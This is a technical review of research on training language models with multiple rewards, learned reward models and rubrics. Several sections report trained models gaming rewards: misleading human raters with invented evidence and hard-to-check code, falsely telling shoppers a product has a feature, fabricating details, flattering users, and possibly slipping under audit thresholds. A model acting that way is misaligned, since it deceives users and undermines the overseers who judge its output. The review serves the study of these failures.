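### Training checkable and subjective rewards together

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on objectives that differ in how well software can check them. In mathematics, the objectives were correct answers, which a program can verify, and engaging explanations, which a language model judged after being calibrated on human ratings.

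The policy has one shared network and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each training pair belongs to one objective and is used to update that objective's head and the shared network by DPO. When the policy generates an answer, each head scores the possible next words, and a weighted average of these scores determines the word probabilities. Users can change the weights in this average without retraining the policy. The table shows the results in mathematics.

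| Method | Correct answers | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.50 |
| Multi-objective DPO | 72.8% | 0.74 |
| Average of separate DPO models | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Separate heads, equal weights | 72.5% | 0.87 |

Engagement improved greatly with almost no difference in accuracy. The advantage was smaller in tutoring conversations about programming, where the equal-weight policy had the highest engagement score (0.45) but an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary DPO on the pooled data.

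Separate heads helped most when the objectives conflicted. On pairs where the more helpful response was the less honest one, ordinary DPO reduced the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07 and the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34. With separate heads, the honesty score was 0.35 and the helpfulness score was 0.61.

The paper also directly tests the effect of neglecting an objective, though when choosing answers rather than in training. The starting model proposed several versions of each next step, and a reward model picked one. When the reward model scored only accuracy, the share of correct math answers rose from 68.5% to 76.3%, while engagement fell from 0.51 to 0.47. In tutoring, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 71.3%, while engagement fell by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. Shen and colleagues nonetheless describe the objectives left out as staying close to their original levels.

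Other combinations did not conflict. Selecting for engagement alone slightly raised accuracy in both settings, and selecting for helpfulness alone raised honesty from 0.30 to 0.41. Training on both objectives beforehand also limited how much selecting for one lowered the other. When the team selected the two-headed math policy's steps with a stronger accuracy scorer, accuracy reached 80.0% and engagement fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

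### Ranking responses by dominance

The method of Yamashita and colleagues uses dominance to compare individual responses during training. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and verifiers mark each requirement as met or not met. Suppose three programs have these results on three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail |
| B | fail | fail | pass |
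| C | pass | fail | fail |

A dominates C because it passes every test C passes and one more. B passes a test that A and C fail, so neither dominates it, and B doesn't dominate either of them. An all-pass reward would treat all three programs as equal failures, and a pass-rate reward would rank A above both B and C.

The policy gives each response a score $s=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as in DPO. These scores determine a probability for every possible ranking of the group. Training raises the total probability of the rankings that agree with all the observed cases of dominance. Here, three of the six rankings put A above C, and their probabilities add up to

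$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_C}}.$$

B's score cancels out, so B has no effect on this update.

In the FizzBuzz task, programs from pass-rate training almost always failed on the number 33, while training on dominance raised the chance of handling it correctly to 99.28%. On short programming problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with dominance and the ranking method passed every test in 44.7% of cases, against 42.5% for pass-rate GRPO. Replacing dominance with pass rates gave 42.0%, and using dominance inside GRPO gave 40.5%, so the gain seems to need both dominance and the ranking method. On prompts with up to five instructions, a larger model trained the same way followed every instruction in 61.3% of cases, against 57.1% for pass-rate GRPO.

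Dominance treats all requirements as equally important, which can hurt performance on the one that matters most. This happened in a test that combined math problems with instructions about the form of the answer. When the models answered without reasoning first, the dominance-trained policy followed every instruction in 81.4% of cases, compared with 55.7% for GRPO with an all-pass reward, but it solved only 26.9% of the problems, compared with 31.4%. A correct answer with a forbidden comma doesn't dominate a wrong answer without one, so the method doesn't rank it higher. The dominance-trained policy still gave slightly more answers that were correct and followed every instruction, 21.4% compared with 20.2%. When the models could reason first, it also had higher accuracy than all-pass GRPO.

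### Dominance with many objectives

Dominance becomes rarer with each added objective, so Pareto optimality rules out fewer options. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate the chance that one of two random options dominates the other. If the $m$ objectives are independent and ties never occur, the option that wins on the first objective must also win on the other $m-1$ to dominate, so the chance is $1/2^{m-1}$, or one in two for two objectives and one in 512 for ten. In their simulated problems, fewer than 5% of the options were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

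A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs. With ten independent scores, one response would dominate the other in an average of only 0.23 pairs per group, so most groups would provide no training signal for the policy.

Dominance is more common with pass-or-fail checks because they allow ties. If each of ten independent checks has a 50% pass rate, the chance that one of two responses dominates the other is $2(0.75^{10}-0.5^{10})$, or about 11%, which gives 13 such pairs per group. Real checks also tend to be positively correlated, since a better program usually passes more tests, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that this makes dominance more common. Yamashita and colleagues found that at most about 1.3% of groups had differing results but no dominance. Their instruction-following prompts had at most eight requirements, so dominance could still be rare with long rubrics, especially if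 the criteria conflict.

An unreliable judge makes the problem worse. Suppose a perfect verifier checks correctness, and three other objectives receive random scores without ties. A correct response then dominates an incorrect one only if it also scores higher on all three, which has a one in eight chance. In a weighted sum, a developer can reduce a bad judge's influence by giving it a small weight. Under dominance, a response that scores even 0.01 lower than another on any objective cannot dominate it, however unreliable the judge for that objective is. Rounding the scores or turning them into pass-or-fail checks would help.

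*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the two approaches. It ranks an agent's attempts by dominance and then separates attempts of equal rank with a weighted sum. This provides a signal when dominance is rare, but the developer has to choose exchange rates again.

### An unmeasured objective and the front

A dominance comparison is only safe if it includes everything that matters. Suppose two medical answers receive these scores out of 10, but training measures only the first two qualities:

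| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Safety warnings (unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 9 |

X dominates Y on the measured qualities, so the method discards Y or trains the policy to make it less likely relative to X. Once warnings are included, neither answer dominates the other, and many patients would gladly give up one point of correctness for five points of warnings. A weighted sum of the two measured scores would also wrongly rank X above Y with any positive weight on correctness. Measuring the warnings would keep Y on the Pareto front, but someone would still have to decide that Y is better.

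The front can also keep options that are terrible on an unmeasured objective. Suppose option $a$ is Pareto-optimal on $m$ measured objectives, and no other option has exactly the same measured scores. If we add another objective and some option $b$ dominates $a$ on all $m+1$, then $b$ is at least as good as $a$ on the original $m$. Because $a$'s scores are unique, $b$ must also be strictly better on at least one of them. But then $b$ already dominated $a$ before the addition, which contradicts the assumption that $a$ was Pareto-optimal. Therefore $a$ stays Pareto-optimal however badly it scores on the new objective.

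The proof never uses $a$'s score on the new objective, so that score can be arbitrarily low. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) lists the general principle that Pareto-optimal solutions stay Pareto-optimal when objectives are added, and that other solutions may become Pareto-optimal too. *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (2016) also argues by contradiction that the new front contains the old one.

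The condition about ties is necessary, however. If a third answer Z scored 8, 7 and 9, it would tie with X on the two measured objectives and dominate X once warnings were also counted.

Pareto optimality is a weak guarantee. If brevity is one of the objectives, a blank answer is Pareto-optimal because nothing else is as short, even if the other objectives include correctness, completeness and safety. A policy that is Pareto-optimal for helpfulness and harmlessness may likewise be very dishonest, and adding an honesty score would not remove it from the Pareto front. To exclude it, the developer has to set a minimum level of honesty or decide how much honesty is worth relative to the other objectives.

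Lee and colleagues point out that when an objective has zero weight, it may be possible to improve it without worsening the others. Ties give developers this opportunity for unmeasured objectives. If six of 16 programs pass every test, a reviewer can choose the most readable of the six without passing fewer tests. Training on dominance leaves those six unordered, so it neither favors nor penalizes the most readable one. With finely graded scores, exact ties are rare, and choosing a more readable program usually means accepting a slightly lower measured score.

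## Training experiments with learned preference rewards

Weights, constraints and Pareto rankings require a separate score for each objective. A reward model trained on people's preferences gives only one score, which weights the objectives implicitly. Researchers train policies on this score and measure the results with a gold reward to find out which qualities the score rewards and what happens to the others.

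### Gold rewards from a larger model

People are the natural source of a gold reward, but finding where that reward peaks takes more human judgments than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. The gold model labeled pairs of responses, and the team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

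The result was overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The peak comes at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their policies could move further before the gold reward fell.

More comparisons also help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one. The largest gain in gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the relationship is proportional, going from a thousand comparisons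 to a million increases the gain by only 41%.

Both studies treat the gold model's scores as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues point out that human labelers may choose a response that only appears to do what they want, and that their design leaves this error out.

### Judges with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that error with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). One 7-billion-parameter model read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Another model wrote programs for algorithmic problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

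The team trained the reading model on two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In a pilot study for programming, raters wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Rater errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
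|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the output after training, but its correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged whether the output was correct more than half the time after training.

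The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so raters relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the rater's first test, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set. When the team trained on true correctness instead, correctness rose, and wrong answers misled raters far less often.

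The reading result is less reliable than the programming one. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the story as input. The training software also cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained policies gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

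Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in their main text, or from 36% to 70% in their training curve. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study or the other two settings. In the programming task, about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

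The original team replied, in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong (*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*), that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article either. On either account, the reward model couldn't check correctness, so a right choice earned nothing unless it came with a better argument. The repeat experiment suggests that accuracy improves when the reward model can see the story. But the repeat also restored the story to the policy, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better checking.

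In a later experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. A customer wants a certain feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product shows that the feature is present, absent or unknown. After training, the share of responses claiming that the product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was absent, and from 20.9% to 84.5% when it was unknown. A language model classified these claims. Customers are presumably happier with a yes than with a no, so the reward was probably perverse, meaning that honesty lowered it, but the experiment did not compare it with other kinds of reward.

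### Two equally accurate reward models

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that were equally accurate overall but favored different habits. The title comes from economics, where a firm seeks rent if it earns money from a regulator's decisions without producing anything of matching value. In the paper, the rent of a response is its proxy reward minus its gold reward.

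The team started with small models from three families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo. All three generated responses to the same 20,000 prompts, and the gold reward labeled the better response in 111,515 pairs. The team trained every proxy on pairs from this pool. With equal data, the Qwen proxy was more accurate than the others, so the team trained it on only 3,000 pairs to lower its accuracy to theirs. The Qwen and Llama proxies chosen for reinforcement learning then each agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of held-out pairs, so a difference in overall accuracy can't explain any difference in behavior between policies trained on them.

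The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Because these two models could make the same mistakes, the team also asked two judge models from another family, Gemma, to compare pairs of responses. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of pairs. The paper reports all rewards in standard deviations of the scores that the starting models' responses received.

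The reinforcement learning experiments used all four combinations of a Qwen or Llama policy with a Qwen or Llama proxy, with three runs of 600 steps each. OLMo appeared only in tests that selected the highest-scoring of up to 256 responses.

### Why the gold reward leveled off

The paper summarizes each run by the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not back:

$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p},$$

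where $\Delta z_g$ and $\Delta z_p$ are the changes in gold and proxy reward since the start of training. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. At the end of training it was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker Llama starting model, which left less real quality to gain.

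Most of the unbacked gain came late. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the unbacked share of the gain was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. In all four combinations of policy and proxy, the gold reward ended no more than 0.10 below its peak. The Gemma judges preferred the final responses from the Qwen-Qwen combination to the starting model's in 66.6% of comparisons, so training improved the responses overall.

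The team credits the KL penalty for the absence of a collapse. Its coefficient was 0.005, so moving the policy another 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence) from the starting model was worthwhile only if it raised the proxy reward by at least 0.05. The policies ended 112 to 261 nats away, which incurred a penalty of about 0.6 to 1.3. The penalty helps because it keeps the policy from reaching the region where the gold reward falls.

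This explanation agrees with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose main experiments had no KL penalty and showed a fall in gold reward. When they added a penalty, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The newer paper offers little direct evidence for the explanation. In an exploratory run with a weaker coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward fell by 0.067 after its peak, and with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05 it fell by at most 0.007. But declines in the ordinary runs ranged from 0 to 0.10, which includes all of these values.

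A flat gold reward can also hide large changes in single qualities.

### Invented details and unanswered questions

To find out which features the proxies over-rewarded, the team removed one feature at a time from finished responses and scored them again. For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in rent. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. Greater length was associated with 14% to 30% of the increase, but this estimate is only correlational and overlaps with formatting.

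The team then gave the policies two sets of about 300 questions. One set contained ordinary factual questions, and the other contained questions about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest model should admit that it can't verify such items. Another model labeled the responses, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

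| Policy | Proxy | Invents details | Leaves factual question unanswered | Answers it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (starting model) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | none (starting model) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

The starting models already invented details most of the time, and training on the Qwen proxy strengthened that tendency. Training on the Llama proxy changed behavior much more. The resulting policies usually stopped inventing details, but they also stopped answering ordinary questions and typically explained how the user could look up the answer instead. A developer who tested only for fabrication would have judged the Llama proxy highly successful.

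Neither proxy can check facts, so each scores responses on features that often accompany a good answer. The Qwen proxy favors confident detail, and the Llama proxy favors signs of diligence. On the starting models' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 higher than honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. Replacing an invented detail with an honest admission of uncertainty would therefore lower the training reward, so this is a case of perverse reward.

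The Llama proxy's early scores predicted less well what its policies would learn. On the starting models' responses, it scored invented details between 0 and 0.56 higher than honest uncertainty, yet both policies trained on it invented far less. One possible explanation is that this comparison leaves out responses that deflect the question, which may have scored higher than either. On the trained Qwen policy's responses, however, the proxy scored invented details 0.47 to 0.59 lower than honest uncertainty. To predict such effects, developers would have to repeat the comparison during training and include every common kind of response.

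### Sycophancy without a reward

Sycophancy, here the tendency to accept a user's mistake, did not increase. The team repeated the factual questions with a hesitant suggestion that the wrong answer was right. Responses that accepted the mistake received about the same proxy reward as the others, with differences between −0.21 and 0.18, although their gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 lower. The proxies therefore barely rewarded or penalized resistance to wrong suggestions, which was an unmonitored objective.

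The starting models were already very sycophantic. A wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama, counting only answers that committed to the right or the wrong option. After training, these figures had changed by at most 9 points. The figure for the Llama policy trained on the Llama proxy is very uncertain because that policy rarely committed to an answer.

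The proxies' checks caught neither invention nor sycophancy, but one proxy gave extra reward for invention, and none did for sycophancy. Resistance to wrong suggestions was not neglected even though it went unrewarded, probably because it takes little extra effort, unlike the qualities in Wang and Huang's theorem.

Another part of the table may show mild neglect. Under the Qwen proxy, correct answers to ordinary questions fell by 5 or 6 points, although the policies left no more questions unanswered than before. The drop could come from effort shifting to rewarded features such as formatting, but the experiment did not test this.

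Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition for growth. When a response either agrees with the mistake or doesn't, the ideal KL-penalized policy agrees more often than the starting model exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{does not agree}\big],$$

with both averages taken over the starting model's responses. Suppose half of those responses agree, and agreement always adds 0.1 to an otherwise constant reward. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the policy agrees 88% of the time. Without the bonus, it stays at half.

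The exponential gives the highest rewards much more influence than an average does. A few sycophantic responses with extreme scores can make sycophancy grow even if agreement earns less on average, so the small average differences that Wang and colleagues measured don't guarantee that sycophancy will stay stable. Shapira and colleagues report that in their own experiments, rewards often favored one side and behavior then shifted. Wang and colleagues also expect sycophancy to grow under a reward model that favors agreement.

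The training prompts also rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so both sets of test questions measured habits that carried over from ordinary prompts. Training can reward confident detail on almost any prompt, but it can reward agreement with a user's mistake only when the prompt contains one. Sycophancy might have changed more if the training data had contained many mistaken suggestions.

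### Frequent mild checks and rare severe ones

Wang and colleagues also tested how much a limited number of trusted checks can help. Using the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, they audited each training response at random with probability $p$. Unaudited responses earned the proxy reward as usual, while an audited response earned

$$R = z_g - F\max(0,\ \rho-\tau),$$

where $z_g$ is its gold reward, $\rho$ its rent and $F$ the size of the fine. The tolerance $\tau$ was high enough to spare 90% of the starting models' responses. In the three main conditions $pF = 1$, so a response with a given excess rent faced the same average fine in each. Because the gold reward was now part of training, the Gemma judges measured the results.

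| Responses audited | Fine $F$ | Final policy preferred to starting model | Unbacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Rare severe audits halved the unbacked share but hardly improved the responses in the judges' view. Frequent mild audits did better on both measures, and most of the improvement in quality came between 2% and 5%. The estimated trend is 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in audits, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. (The negative share in the last row means that the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.)

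A likely reason is that rare audits add noise to training. If a response's rent exceeds the tolerance by 1, its average fine is 1 in all three conditions, but the standard deviation of the fine is 7 with 2% audits and 2 with 20% audits. At 2%, the few fined responses dominated the updates.

Frequent audits also bring more gold reward into training, which could raise quality without any deterrence. The run with 5% audits and no fine gained 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points with the fine, so the fine seems to account for most of the gain at that rate. There was no such comparison at 20%.

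These audits were cheap because a model did them. A run produced 307,200 responses, so auditing 5% meant about 15,000 gold evaluations. Hiring clinicians to grade the responses would be expensive even at that rate.

Auditing suspicious responses improved the policy about as much per audit as auditing at random did. In this version, the team audited a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it well above a proxy from another family. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the starting models' responses, but the proxies disagreed more as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. The final policy won 73.1% of comparisons.

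A policy can also learn to avoid audits that follow a predictable rule. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Two common remedies produced worse responses than training without audits. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%. The other remedy, a simple ensemble that rewards the lower of two proxies' scores, is at best a partial fix. It cut the unbacked share to 22%, but responses grew to 728 tokens and the win rate was only 61.4%.

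### Better reward models and larger policies

Training the proxy on more data reduced the problem. When the team selected the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the unbacked share fell from 42% with proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000. Proxies scored responses from their own model family about 0.1 higher, but policies did not learn to exploit a proxy from their own family any more than one from another family.

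The team's own models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. To see whether any of the same habits appear in larger models, they examined publicly released versions from successive training stages of three series with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. During preference training with DPO, the share of responses with structured formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points. It then stayed flat through the final stage, which rewarded verifiable answers without a reward model.

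Formatting was also the habit that the Qwen proxy rewarded most, so this part of the small-scale result appears in larger models. However, the comparison covers only habits that simple rules can detect, so it does not test whether preference training made the larger models invent facts or leave questions unanswered. Some users may also welcome the extra formatting.

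## Training experiments with rubric rewards

A rubric lists its criteria separately, so researchers can track each one through training and change how the criteria combine, which they can't do with a reward model's single score. Several 2026 experiments used rubrics this way to study why answers can get worse while their rubric scores rise. There are four possible explanations: the judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, the rubric may omit important qualities, it may give some qualities far more weight than others, or adding up the criteria may let an answer make up for failing a crucial one by meeting easy ones.

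### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to separate judge errors from gaps in the rubric. In the first, the training judge and a panel of three stronger models applied the same rubric to the same answers, so any difference in scores came from the judging. In the second, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If removing the rubric reverses the panel's preference, the rubric probably omits something that matters to overall quality.

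For the first comparison, the team trained some policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong one on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one.

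The judges mostly erred in three ways. In 36% of the wrong credits, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits, in nearly the same proportions.

The second comparison used the medical policy trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The panel also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7:

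| Quality | Starting model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Brevity | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

The instructions for these ratings told the panel to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favored the starting model because its answers were about a third as long. The correctness scale also counted errors, with five or more false claims earning the lowest rating. An answer with three times as many claims can therefore score lower even if the share of false claims is the same. Counting errors is defensible because a patient can act on any false claim, but the drop in correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the policy became less accurate per claim.

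Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the decline because they mostly rewarded adding content. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

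The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. For a given prompt, versions of the policy that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to write longer answers and make more false claims. The team didn't train on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline would shrink, and they trained each configuration only once.

The team also tested the same policy on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, where 22.5% of the weight rewards avoiding something. The losses were smaller there, at 1.38 points for brevity and 0.24 overall. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that balance can't explain the smaller losses, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the panel didn't use them for these ratings. Differences between the prompts more likely explain the result.

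Another result may help explain why the answers grew so long. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the starting model scored 0.75 with the panel, compared with 0.25 without it. The model could therefore meet most criteria when they were in its prompt. Without the rubric in the prompt, training with the weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. When the criteria aren't in the prompt, an answer that mentions more things has a better chance of meeting them.

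### The same criteria with a different sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the addition itself causes the problem. Its main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and measured two HealthBench scores. Coverage uses criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is from a different model family than the training judge, scored both.

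Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. Answers became about four times as long. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a long text. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness fell by 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps.

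The incentive was visible before training. The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. The last two columns of the table show alternatives to the weighted sum.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
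| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, dropping the key advice and naming one more item raises an answer's score by about 6 points. The reward works against brevity, because removing an empty mention lowers the score. The key advice is closer to being neglected, since including it earns almost nothing.

Grouping changes these incentives by sorting a rubric's criteria into a few sets and giving credit for a set only if the answer satisfies all of it. Let $q_i = 1$ if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$. The reward is

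$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i\in I_k} |w_i|.$$

Suppose a group has four criteria of weight 1, and the policy independently meets each of three easy criteria 90% of the time and one hard criterion 20% of the time. Under a weighted sum, raising any rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same increase adds $4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.29$ for the hard criterion and $4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.065$ for an easy one, so improving the hard criterion adds 4.5 times as much.

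The paper's full method, ProRubric, also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which a response earns nothing for that group. It can penalize harmful additions that no original criterion mentions. The judge reads the description and returns one verdict per group.

One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorted the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the examination and communicating clearly. The reward still adds the groups together, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. Recognizing the emergency carries 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails to send the patient to urgent care can still earn 75% of the reward.

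### Results of changing the reward

The table shows the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
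| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. But a single rating for the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered ProRubric's score by 2.3 points, which is small given the variation between runs. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from not scoring each criterion separately and summing the scores.

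Length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but didn't reverse the drop, although the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A hard limit also doesn't teach the policy which content to leave out.

With the weighted sum, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose by less than 2 points over the untrained model. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, which kept most of the appropriateness and nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage.

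The control for the judge is less conclusive. Two other models also found that appropriateness fell under the weighted sum and partly recovered under ProRubric. They disagreed about the size of the fall, which was 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 8 according to a model from the training judge's family. All these checks changed the judge used for evaluation, and none changed the one used for training. Errors by the training judge may have contributed, because the model from its family became much more lenient than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the trained policy's answers. Before training, it passed 27.5% of the physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After training on the weighted sum, the figure was 44% to 46%. (Both percentages are shares of all the physician criteria.)

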